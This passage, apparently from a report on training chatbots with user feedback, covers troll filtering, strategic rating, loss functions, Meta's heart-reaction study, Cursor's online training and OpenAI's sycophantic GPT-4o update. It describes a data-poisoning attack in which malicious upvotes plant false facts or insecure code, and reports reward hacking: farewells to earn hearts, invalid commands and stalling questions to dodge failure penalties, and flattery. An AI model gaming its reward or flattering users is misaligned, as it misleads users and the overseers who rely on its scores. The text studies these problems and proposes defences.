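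To find bad labels, Ju and colleagues split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They treated a label as suspicious if it differed from the model's prediction. Removing each suspicious label cut the error rate from 31% to 19%. Removing every label from users who disagreed with the model too often only cut it to 23%, because even trolls label some messages correctly. The best method removed the worst users entirely and then removed individual suspicious labels from everyone else, which cut the error rate to 12%. Perfect knowledge of the trolls would have cut it to 8%.

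The best filter still discarded a lot of good data. Only 54% of the labels it removed were bad, and when there were no trolls, filtering raised the error rate slightly, from 4% to 5%. The filter also failed against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all safe. With these trolls, the error rate was 21% without the filter and 28% with it. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model had little basis for detecting the false labels.

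Ju and colleagues then tried their approach on conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, and 42% of the poor ones to be rude or inappropriate. Looking at a user's other messages again helped identify trolls. These conversations had no user ratings, so the test shows that the method can spot troll messages, but not how well it spots dishonest votes.

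This kind of filter works only if ratings from the same person can be linked. If a company removes that link to protect privacy before it filters, it can judge ratings only one at a time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that companies also can't feasibly manage anonymous users with contracts, entrance tests and questions with known answers, as they would annotators. It proposes instead using known gaps in performance between models to decide how much weight each user's comparisons deserve. Roughly, someone who keeps preferring the answers of a much weaker model is probably not judging carefully.

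Coordinated campaigns are harder to catch because each account can look ordinary. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) examines a similar problem on the social network X, where users rate notes that add context to posts. The system's filter removed almost all the bad raters until their share passed a threshold, and then it stopped working. When the bad raters coordinated, the filter still caught many of them, but most of the people it removed were honest.

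Agreement alone can't show whether people are conspiring or have all noticed the same mistake. To detect manipulation, a company might look for bursts of similar ratings from new accounts, or for many prompts with nearly the same wording. But thirty nurses who all click thumbs-down on the same bad advice about a drug would also produce a burst of similar ratings.

### Planting false information with votes

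Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one malicious user's votes can influence a model despite everyone else's, using small open models. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate answers, like any user, but couldn't edit the answers or the training data. The attacker got the model to produce a false statement some of the time and upvoted those answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these ratings mixed with ordinary feedback.

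With 200 malicious ratings among 2,000, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal as much as 65% of the time in a two-way multiple-choice test, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The number of malicious ratings mattered much more than their share of the total. With 100 malicious ratings among some 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine check would have missed the attack.

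The effect was weaker when the model answered in its own words, as a chatbot normally does. At the usual volumes, the false facts didn't appear. When half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of answers repeated the false facts. The exception was insecure computer code, which the model wrote in 60% of open-ended tests, perhaps because it had already learned the insecure pattern and the ratings only had to make it more likely. A second training method gave much smaller effects, about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers.

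Hillel and colleagues show that one user's votes can change a small model's answers to all users, though planting a new fact in ordinary conversation took an implausible number of votes. They couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems. They call for companies to audit and clean user feedback, but don't test a defence.

Some defences follow from these results. Since the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share of the data, a company should limit how many ratings from one account can enter training, and shouldn't rely on the volume of other ratings to outweigh an attacker's. It can exclude ratings of answers whose content the user's own prompt dictated. It can also check factual claims against sources before rewarding them, and test the new model for unexpected changes in what it asserts. An attacker with many accounts can get around the limit per account, but not so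 easily around the other defences.

### Strategic ratings and the median

Users can misreport their ratings without being malicious. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. The first person suspects that the others like the answer more than she does, so she reports 0. The average falls to 4, closer to her honest rating.

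If the company uses the median, the middle rating when all are in order, she gains nothing by exaggerating her 3 to a 0. The median of 3, 6 and 6 is 6, and so is the median of 0, 6 and 6. In general, a rater below the median can move it only by reporting a number above it, which pushes the result further from her own view.

The median is *strategy-proof* here, meaning that no rater can get a result she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. This assumes that each rater wants the result as close as possible to her honest rating, and that each person submits only one rating. If the first person opens two more accounts and enters an honest 3 from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median drops from 6 to 3. Conitzer and colleagues use the term *false-name-proof* for procedures in which nobody gains by using several accounts.

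Training a chatbot involves many qualities at once, which gives raters more ways to manipulate the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two qualities, which we can think of as brevity and sourcing. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about sourcing. The company can choose a balanced style that scores 0.5 on both, or a terse one that scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sourcing. If both raters report honestly, the balanced style wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike sourcing as much as he likes brevity, he cancels out the second rater's preference. The balanced style's total drops to 0.5, and the terse style wins with 0.75. The first rater gains 0.25, while the second rater's score falls from 0.5 to 0.

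Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can, at worst, make the outcome of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with *k* raters, any method that fully protects against such manipulation (a "strategy-proof" method) can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best possible model would provide. With ten raters, that is a tenth. This is because, by a classic voting theorem, a strategy-proof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either approach can produce an outcome that suits almost nobody.

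They propose a compromise that estimates how much each rater values each quality, takes the median for each quality, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under this method the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to

√(d / n)

where *d* is the number of qualities and *n* is the number of comparisons each rater has made. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The guarantee also needs strong assumptions, including that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities and that the company can adjust each quality independently of the rest. It suits a panel of annotators who each make thousands of comparisons much better than millions of users who click twice a year.

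*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a limiting case in which ordinary RLHF becomes strategy-proof. In that case, raters can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it. This suggests that exaggeration is the main danger. Users can't exaggerate in a single thumbs rating, but they can still click more often or open more accounts. All these results concern what raters could gain from manipulation, not how many chatbot users actually attempt it.

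### Auditing a filter for lost dissent

Every filter described so far treats unusual ratings as suspicious, so it may remove honest people who disagree with the majority. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) finds that spam filters tended to remove annotators with minority opinions, while most spammers' labels looked much like those of good annotators. The filters worked best when they removed very few people. Under most of the methods tested, removing more reduced the variety of opinion without catching spammers more accurately.

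Filtering feedback can also change what the majority judges harmful. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's judgment flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that inconsistent answers often don't express real preferences. They may be right, but a technical decision about cleaning the data still changed the judgment on those prompts.

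*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical method for separating spam from disagreement that consistently follows group lines. In simulations, it recovered the views of a minority that supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. But it overestimated disagreement when there was very little and underestimated it when there was a lot. Some items may also have too few minority annotators for the method to work. The section on contested questions covers what companies can do with real disagreement.

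A company can audit any filter if it keeps the ratings it discards and records why it discarded them. The first step is to compare removal rates between groups, such as users of different languages or people on different sides of a dispute. Suppose a filter removes 180 of 9,000 English-speaking raters (2%) and 100 of 1,000 Welsh-speaking raters (10%). The filter could be biased against Welsh speakers, or a larger share of them could be trolls.

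The next step is therefore to have people read a random sample of the discarded ratings, along with the conversations, mixed with ratings the filter kept so that the reviewers can't tell which were removed. If they conclude that 20% of the removed English speakers and 80% of the removed Welsh speakers were honest, the filter has wrongly removed about 36 English speakers (0.4% of all English speakers) and 80 Welsh speakers (8% of all Welsh speakers). The reviewers need to include Welsh speakers, or they may repeat the filter's mistakes.

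The company should also train the reward model with and without the filter and list the prompts on which the preferred answer changes. If most of these prompts are about spreadsheets, the filter is probably removing noise, but if most are about immigration, someone should find out whose ratings were removed. Conitzer and colleagues warn that people with the power to correct feedback could use it to remove inconvenient feedback on purpose, which is a good reason to let someone outside the company choose the sample and read the discarded ratings. That person could read the nurses' thirty chats to see what the nurses were complaining about and check the advice against a drug reference.

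## Turning user feedback into fine-tuning

When a formula fails, the spreadsheet user can click thumbs-down, type that column D contains words as well as numbers, or paste in a formula that works. Even if all three pass the company's filters, they can't change the model until they are used to define a loss, a number that training lowers by adjusting the model. Clicks, complaints and corrected answers each require a different loss.

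### Ideal answers as examples

The corrected formula is the easiest to use, because supervised fine-tuning needs only a prompt and a good answer. The developer runs the model over both and records the probability it gave to each successive piece of the ideal answer. The loss is

−Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt, *yᵢ* is the *i*th piece of the ideal answer, and Σ adds up the terms for all the pieces. A piece to which the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 1% adds 4.61. Training therefore pushes hardest where the user's text was furthest from what the model would have written. Those are the places where she knew something the model didn't, but also the places where she made a mistake.

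This formula doesn't account for whether the ideal answer is right, so the company has to check that first. It can run a spreadsheet formula on a test file and compare factual claims with a source. It should also check whether the answer follows from the prompt. If the user's spreadsheet formula skips text in column D but her prompt never mentioned any, training teaches the model to guess at a quirk of her file, and the next person with the same prompt gets a needlessly complicated formula. Adding her explanation to the prompt would fix this. Corrections that rest on private knowledge, such as her firm's opening hours, are riskier, because a model trained to state facts it had no way of knowing may become more likely to make facts up. A reviewer should also remove details about other people, because a model can memorise its training examples.

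A few bad examples can do a lot of damage, at least in small models. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Across 97 two-week runs on an online shopping task, runs tended to end worse when failed attempts made up a larger share of the training examples (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). One version of the judge counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. Each night's model produced the next day's examples, so mistakes could compound, which can't happen in a single round of fine-tuning.

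### Predicting a thumbs-up

For thumbs ratings, the developer can train a reward model to estimate *p*, the probability that a user who rates this answer to this prompt will click thumbs-up. Let *s* be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The loss for each rating is

−[ s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p) ]

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. If the reward model predicts a 90% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.11 when the user clicks thumbs-up and 2.30 when she clicks thumbs-down. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, binary cross-entropy doesn't require a second answer for comparison.

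When each prompt has only one rated answer, a reward model can lower its loss a good deal by learning which topics get more approval. For example, it can learn to recognise a request for a wedding toast without learning which toasts are good. In a long conversation, it is also hard for the model to infer whether the user was rating the last answer or the whole exchange.

Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of pairwise comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the intact pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This suggests that the missing second answer is a minor problem at the scale of a large chatbot.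 But annotators had supplied the labels, so the test doesn't account for how lopsided real clicks are.

Developers can also train a conventional reward model on errors that users report, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A report that an answer is false is more useful than a thumbs-down alone because it identifies the problem.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's study of heart reactions is the fullest public account of training a large chatbot on clicks. Han and colleagues wanted feedback that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down with whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for how much each person used the chatbot that first day. Hearts had a stronger positive association with staying than thumbs-up did, and thumbs-down had a negative one. People who like a chatbot may both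 send hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that answers that get hearts make people return. It also doesn't show that returning is good for them.

To train the reward model, Han and colleagues collected a million answers, 100,000 of which had received a heart. That made hearts about a hundred times as common in the training data as in ordinary use. Each example included up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They built the reward model on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on 5,000 later conversations. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it would score the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its scores hardly depended on length (a correlation of 0.10). But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues thought it would probably be useful only for improving tone and style.

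The score predicted hearts very well. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of the chatbot on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. They suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, and a score is most likely to stop predicting well after that kind of training.

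They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the heart reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, that had been trained on annotators' comparisons. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, a reward model picked the best, and training made the chatbot more likely to write that answer. A penalty for drifting kept the chatbot close to its starting point. The three versions differed only in how much weight the heart reward model received.

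| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Hearts from real users, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

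In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The larger gain is convincing, but the smaller one has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when the same person may send dozens. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

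The gain came with a loss of helpfulness, which Han and colleagues report as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness scores come from a Bradley–Terry model and their zero is arbitrary. If the aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline on every prompt, as it did on average, the helpfulness reward model would predict that people prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but it doesn't fit well with the study's claim to have maintained helpfulness.

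The aggressive version also showed clear reward hacking, meaning it raised its measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. People often send a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it wished him well and said goodbye each time. It also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

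Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but that depends on what counts as reward hacking. The moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one pair of answers to an unhappy user, the baseline ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the answer with the higher heart score ended with reassurance and a list of resources. Some users may prefer that, but a chatbot that asks fewer questions will also understand less about their problems.

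### Weighing several rewards

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁ · helpfulness(x, y) + w₂ · safety(x, y) + w₃ · user(x, y)

Each term is a reward model's score for the answer, and each *w* sets how much that score counts. In an invented example, a candid answer gets 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 from the user reward model, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 2.0. Both are equally safe, so safety cancels out. With Meta's weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on the user reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.62. If the user weight alone rises above 0.14, the flattering answer scores higher, and at 0.3 it leads by 1.02 to 0.70.

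A weight's effect also depends on the scale of the scores. A reward that ranges from −10 to 10 will dominate one that ranges from 0 to 1 even if both have the same weight, so developers need to put the rewards on comparable scales for the weights to reflect how much each reward should count.

Unlike this formula, Meta's version never added all three scores together for a single answer. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, and the weights determined how much each task counted in training. On the ordinary user prompts in the heart task, only the heart reward model scored the answers. This may have made the farewells easier to learn, since a pointless goodbye didn't lose points for being unhelpful. As a remedy, Han and colleagues suggest giving heart rewards only to answers that already score well on helpfulness.

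No formula gives the right weights, so a developer normally fixes the main ones, trains a separate model for each of several values of the user weight, and compares the results on tests not used in the reward. People should also read the answers, since an average score would not have revealed the goodbyes. The developer then gives the most promising versions to a random sample of users. Meta tried only two values above zero, understandably, since each training run occupied 256 high-end processors for one or two days.

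Developers also have to test the final combination of changes, not just each change alone, because a safe weight for user feedback can become unsafe when something else in the mixture changes. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened its main reward signal.

### Training directly on good and bad answers

Developers can also fine-tune a chatbot without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea to single answers marked good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from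 a reference point.

The loss for each answer is

- λ₊ · [1 − σ(β(r − z))] if the answer is good
- λ₋ · [1 − σ(β(z − r))] if the answer is bad

Here *r* = log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)), the same logarithm as in the drift penalty. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. An *r* of 12 means that the answer is about 160,000 times as likely as before. For an answer of 300 pieces of text, this takes a rise of only about 4% in the probability of each piece.

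The reference point *z* measures how far the model has drifted overall from its starting point. In theory it is the KL divergence for the prompt. This is slow to compute, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, averaging *r* over these mismatched pairs, and replacing any negative result with zero. Subtracting *z* keeps training from rewarding the model for making all sorts of answers more likely at once, so the model has to learn what is specific to the good ones.

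The function σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. At the start of training, *r* and *z* are both zero, so σ is one-half. With weights of 1, every answer, good or bad, has a loss of 0.5. If *r* later reaches 12 while *z* is 2 and β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.27 for a good answer and rises to 0.73 for a bad one. The factor β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and 0.1 works well in most cases.

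Because the curve flattens at both ends, answers far from the reference point have little effect on training. If *r* is 50 below *z*, a thumbs-up has about 38 times less effect than it would at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as partly an advantage, since an answer to which the model still assigns such a low probability despite its good mark may be mislabelled. They acknowledge that the method may also neglect correct examples that are hard to learn. A minority's considered opinion could look much like a labelling error. They also prove that when people disagree about two answers, the update favours the one the majority prefers if good and bad marks carry equal weight.

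The weights λ₊ and λ₋ correct for having more marks of one kind than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ₊ times the number of good answers is between 1 and 1.5 times λ₋ times the number of bad ones. In the earlier invented example, candid and flattering answers together received 320 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down, so if λ₋ is 1, the recommended range for λ₊ is 0.5 to 0.75. This balances the totals, but three-quarters of the thumbs-up still went to flattering answers, and these two weights can't change that. For tasks such as preventing abusive language, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad answers the greater total weight.

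The method did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it didn't use information about which answers were paired. On school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after this training and 40.0% after DPO. Another model still beat DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of its good examples. In a third test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The model then beat the standard reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO with all the pairs. The margins of error overlap, so it is safer to call this result a tie.

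These are strong results for such a simple signal, but the marks came from relabelling preferred answers in existing preference data as good and rejected ones as bad. Real thumbs ratings come only from users who choose to click, and Liu and colleagues got only mixed results when they trained in a similar way on real users' praise and criticism.

### Learning from the user's next message

A typed complaint contains more information than a good or bad mark, and developers have found several ways to use it. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used GPT-4 to search 148,715 conversations from the WildChat collection for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. About 12.8% contained such signs, and dissatisfaction was more than twice as common as satisfaction. For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, such as shorter and more direct answers,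 and wrote a new answer based on that summary. Each new answer was then marked as preferred and paired with the criticised one, marked as rejected, which gave 20,281 pairs for DPO.

In this procedure, the user rejects one answer but never sees the one that training treats as her choice. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 pairs of answers. When GPT-4 judged without the summary of the user's wishes, it often chose the answer written without that summary. When it used the summary as a checklist, it chose the new answers more than 70% of the time if GPT-4 had written them, but only about half the time if smaller models had. This check shows whether the new answers matched the summary, which could be wrong. Some users also wanted harmful things, so Shi and colleagues told the models to keep the new answers safe and filtered out some conversations.

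In later work from Meta, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. In their first method, a model uses the complaint to rewrite the criticised answer, with the rewrite preferred to the original in training. In their second, which works even when the user didn't complain, a model summarises each user's past conversations into a short profile. A reward model uses the profile to score 64 possible answers, and the best and worst form a preference pair.

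Jin and colleagues started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and didn't want to train it on ChatGPT's text, so they kept the users' messages and had the Llama model write new answers. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer might not apply to the new one, which makes filtering especially important. When Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that an existing reward model scored below the original and removed other low-quality pairs, the first method gained 23.4 points in their user-based test, compared with 2.5 without the filter. They also found that training on pairs worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, probably because the latter makes no use of the answers that failed.

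More recent work does without rewrites. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model look at its own answer twice, once as it originally stood and once with the user's next message in view. For each piece of the answer, they calculate

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where *o* is the user's next message. Training makes pieces with a positive *Aᵢ* more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no to the question of whether water is wet. The model says yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the complaint raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 60% and cuts that of the first word of the explanation from 60% to 3%. The values of *Aᵢ* are then about 0.2 and −3.0, so training mostly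 removes the explanation and leaves the answer alone. A thumbs-down would have counted against both.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The largest improved on all five tests, though mostly by one to three points. The smallest improved by eight points on a test of general chat quality and lost about one point on mathematics and coding. The researchers also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method trains the model to satisfy the user who wrote the message. If the man who quarrelled with his sister replies that the chatbot should take his side, the method will teach the model to side with him.

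Developers can also train a reward model on user messages. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on real conversations without any annotated pairs, scored about as well as conventional ones and in some cases better than models with 70 billion. They did particularly well on tests of correctness, plausibly because users complain about long, wrong answers.

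### Accepted and rejected code

Users can only complain about problems they know about. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers couldn't see whether a service agent had done what they asked. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent.

Programmers are usually better placed to judge a model's output, because they can read the code and run it. The AI code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains the feature on programmers' decisions to accept or reject these suggestions. Programmers make this decision for every suggestion they see, so the company doesn't have to wait for the few people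 who volunteer a rating.

Jain illustrates the reward with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when it would probably be wrong. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. A chatbot trained on thumbs ratings doesn't have this option, since it must answer every prompt.

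This kind of training needs feedback on the current model, so Cursor releases each updated version to its users and collects data from it in one and a half to two hours. The company reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase and people typed about as much as before, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer that they didn't want.

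Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a live comparison, its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company can release a new version every five hours, after automatic tests check whether anything has got worse.

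Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor originally discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. Later the model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling sharply and changed the reward.

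Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people who are trying to finish their work notice when a model doesn't help. This argument is fair for a broken command. It is less convincing for a security flaw that nobody discovers until the next year, because the model will have been rewarded long before then for code that stayed in place. The argument hardly applies to flattery, because a user who enjoys it has no reason to complain.

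### What user feedback improves

| Route | Data needed | What the model learns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with checked ideal answers | To imitate the answers | Copies users' errors and private assumptions |
| Reward model for ratings | Many single ratings, and other rewards to balance them | To write answers that users are likely to rate well | Picks up habits that go with clicks, such as farewells |
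| Kahneman–Tversky Optimization | Answers marked good or bad | To make good answers likelier and bad ones less likely | Neglects hard examples and may neglect minority views |
| Rewrites after complaints | Conversations with complaints, a model to rewrite answers, and a filter | To prefer the rewrite to the original | Rewrites miss what the user wanted |
| Comparison with and without the next message | Conversations with follow-up messages | To answer as if it had already seen the message | Treats one user's wish as everyone's |
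| Accepted and rejected code | Logged decisions and frequent releases | To propose code that users keep | Avoids risky work and misses hidden faults |

The live tests show that training a model on what users do can get them to do it more often. Users gave Meta's chatbot more hearts, and programmers using Cursor accepted a larger share of its suggestions. The Cursor result is better evidence of real benefit, because people rarely keep code they can see is useless.

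It is harder to tell how much the content of users' complaints improves a chatbot, because new answers and a good filter help even without the complaints. Jin and colleagues tested this by training a second chatbot on new answers written without access to the complaint or the original answer. They used OpenAI's o3 model to compare each chatbot's answers with ChatGPT's original answers to the same prompts from real users.

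| | Starting model | Rewrites without complaints | Rewrites with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference on real users' prompts | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

The complaints account for a little under a third of the improvement on real users' prompts, but they add almost nothing on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two standard tests of instruction following. Those tests consist mostly of single, self-contained questions, which leave less for a complaint to clarify. This fits the losses Liu and colleagues found on WildBench, where the prompts already specify what the user wants.

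The clearest benefit of training with complaints is that answers fit the particular user better. When the chatbot also received a profile of the user, it scored 62.5% for personalization after training with complaints, compared with 54.6% after training without them. Ten human judges preferred the model trained on complaints to the starting model 72.6% of the time, so the evidence of improvement over the starting model doesn't come only from an AI judge.

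Feedback can also improve accuracy if it identifies errors, as users' reports probably did for GPT-4. The reward models in *WildReward* did well on correctness, whereas Meta's heart reward model could barely tell true answers from false ones. In Jin and colleagues' test on mathematics, simulated users pointed out which step looked wrong but didn't correct it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

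The variety of users matters too. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 people and another on a similar amount of data from ten people. The first model did better on real users' prompts. This gives companies a reason besides the risk of manipulation to limit how much training data comes from any one account.

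## Checking for models that learn to please the rater

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well on nearly all of the company's pre-release checks, but it flattered users. The checks missed this because none of them measured flattery. A company that trains on user feedback needs tests that distinguish a model that has become more useful from one that has only learned to please users.

### How the GPT-4o update passed

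Besides the thumbs reward, the update included changes meant to make better use of more recent data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Before launch, OpenAI ran the combined model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users.

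In an A/B test, some users then got the new model while others kept the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage in these tests, and the results looked good. Staff who knew the company's rules for model behaviour also talked with the new model, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

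OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease, and it relied on the metrics.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-up to see whether people liked it. Either a more useful model or a more flattering one would pass that test.

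OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, though user feedback had probably also helped cause it. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

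OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer, more cautious account followed, with an early assessment that each of the combined changes may have contributed. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company didn't report a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

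### When a flattering answer wins

As in the earlier example of combined rewards, a flattering answer can win if user approval has enough weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.80 on the primary reward and 0.50 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.75. If *w* is the share of the weight on user approval, the totals are

candid: 0.80(1 − w) + 0.50w = 0.80 − 0.30w

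flattering: 0.60(1 − w) + 0.75w = 0.60 + 0.15w

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or about 44%. Near that point, a small change in *w* can greatly change the model's behaviour. Suppose these are the only two possible answers, the starting model flatters 10% of the time, and the drift penalty has the strength OpenAI used for InstructGPT (β = 0.02). The model that maximises that objective would then behave as follows.

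| Weight on user approval | Candid total | Flattering total | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.710 | 0.645 | 0.4% |
| 40% | 0.680 | 0.660 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.650 | 0.675 | 28% |
| 60% | 0.620 | 0.690 | 79% |

The general threshold is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the candid answer's lead on the primary reward and *b* is the flattering answer's lead on approval. Two changes can therefore each pass a test alone but fail together. Suppose the weight on approval starts at 30%. One team raises it to 35%, which is still below the 44% threshold. Another team changes the primary reward, which cuts the candid answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.12 and lowers the threshold to 32%, still above the original 30% weight. When the company combines the two changes, the 35% weight exceeds the 32% threshold, so the flattering answer scores higher.

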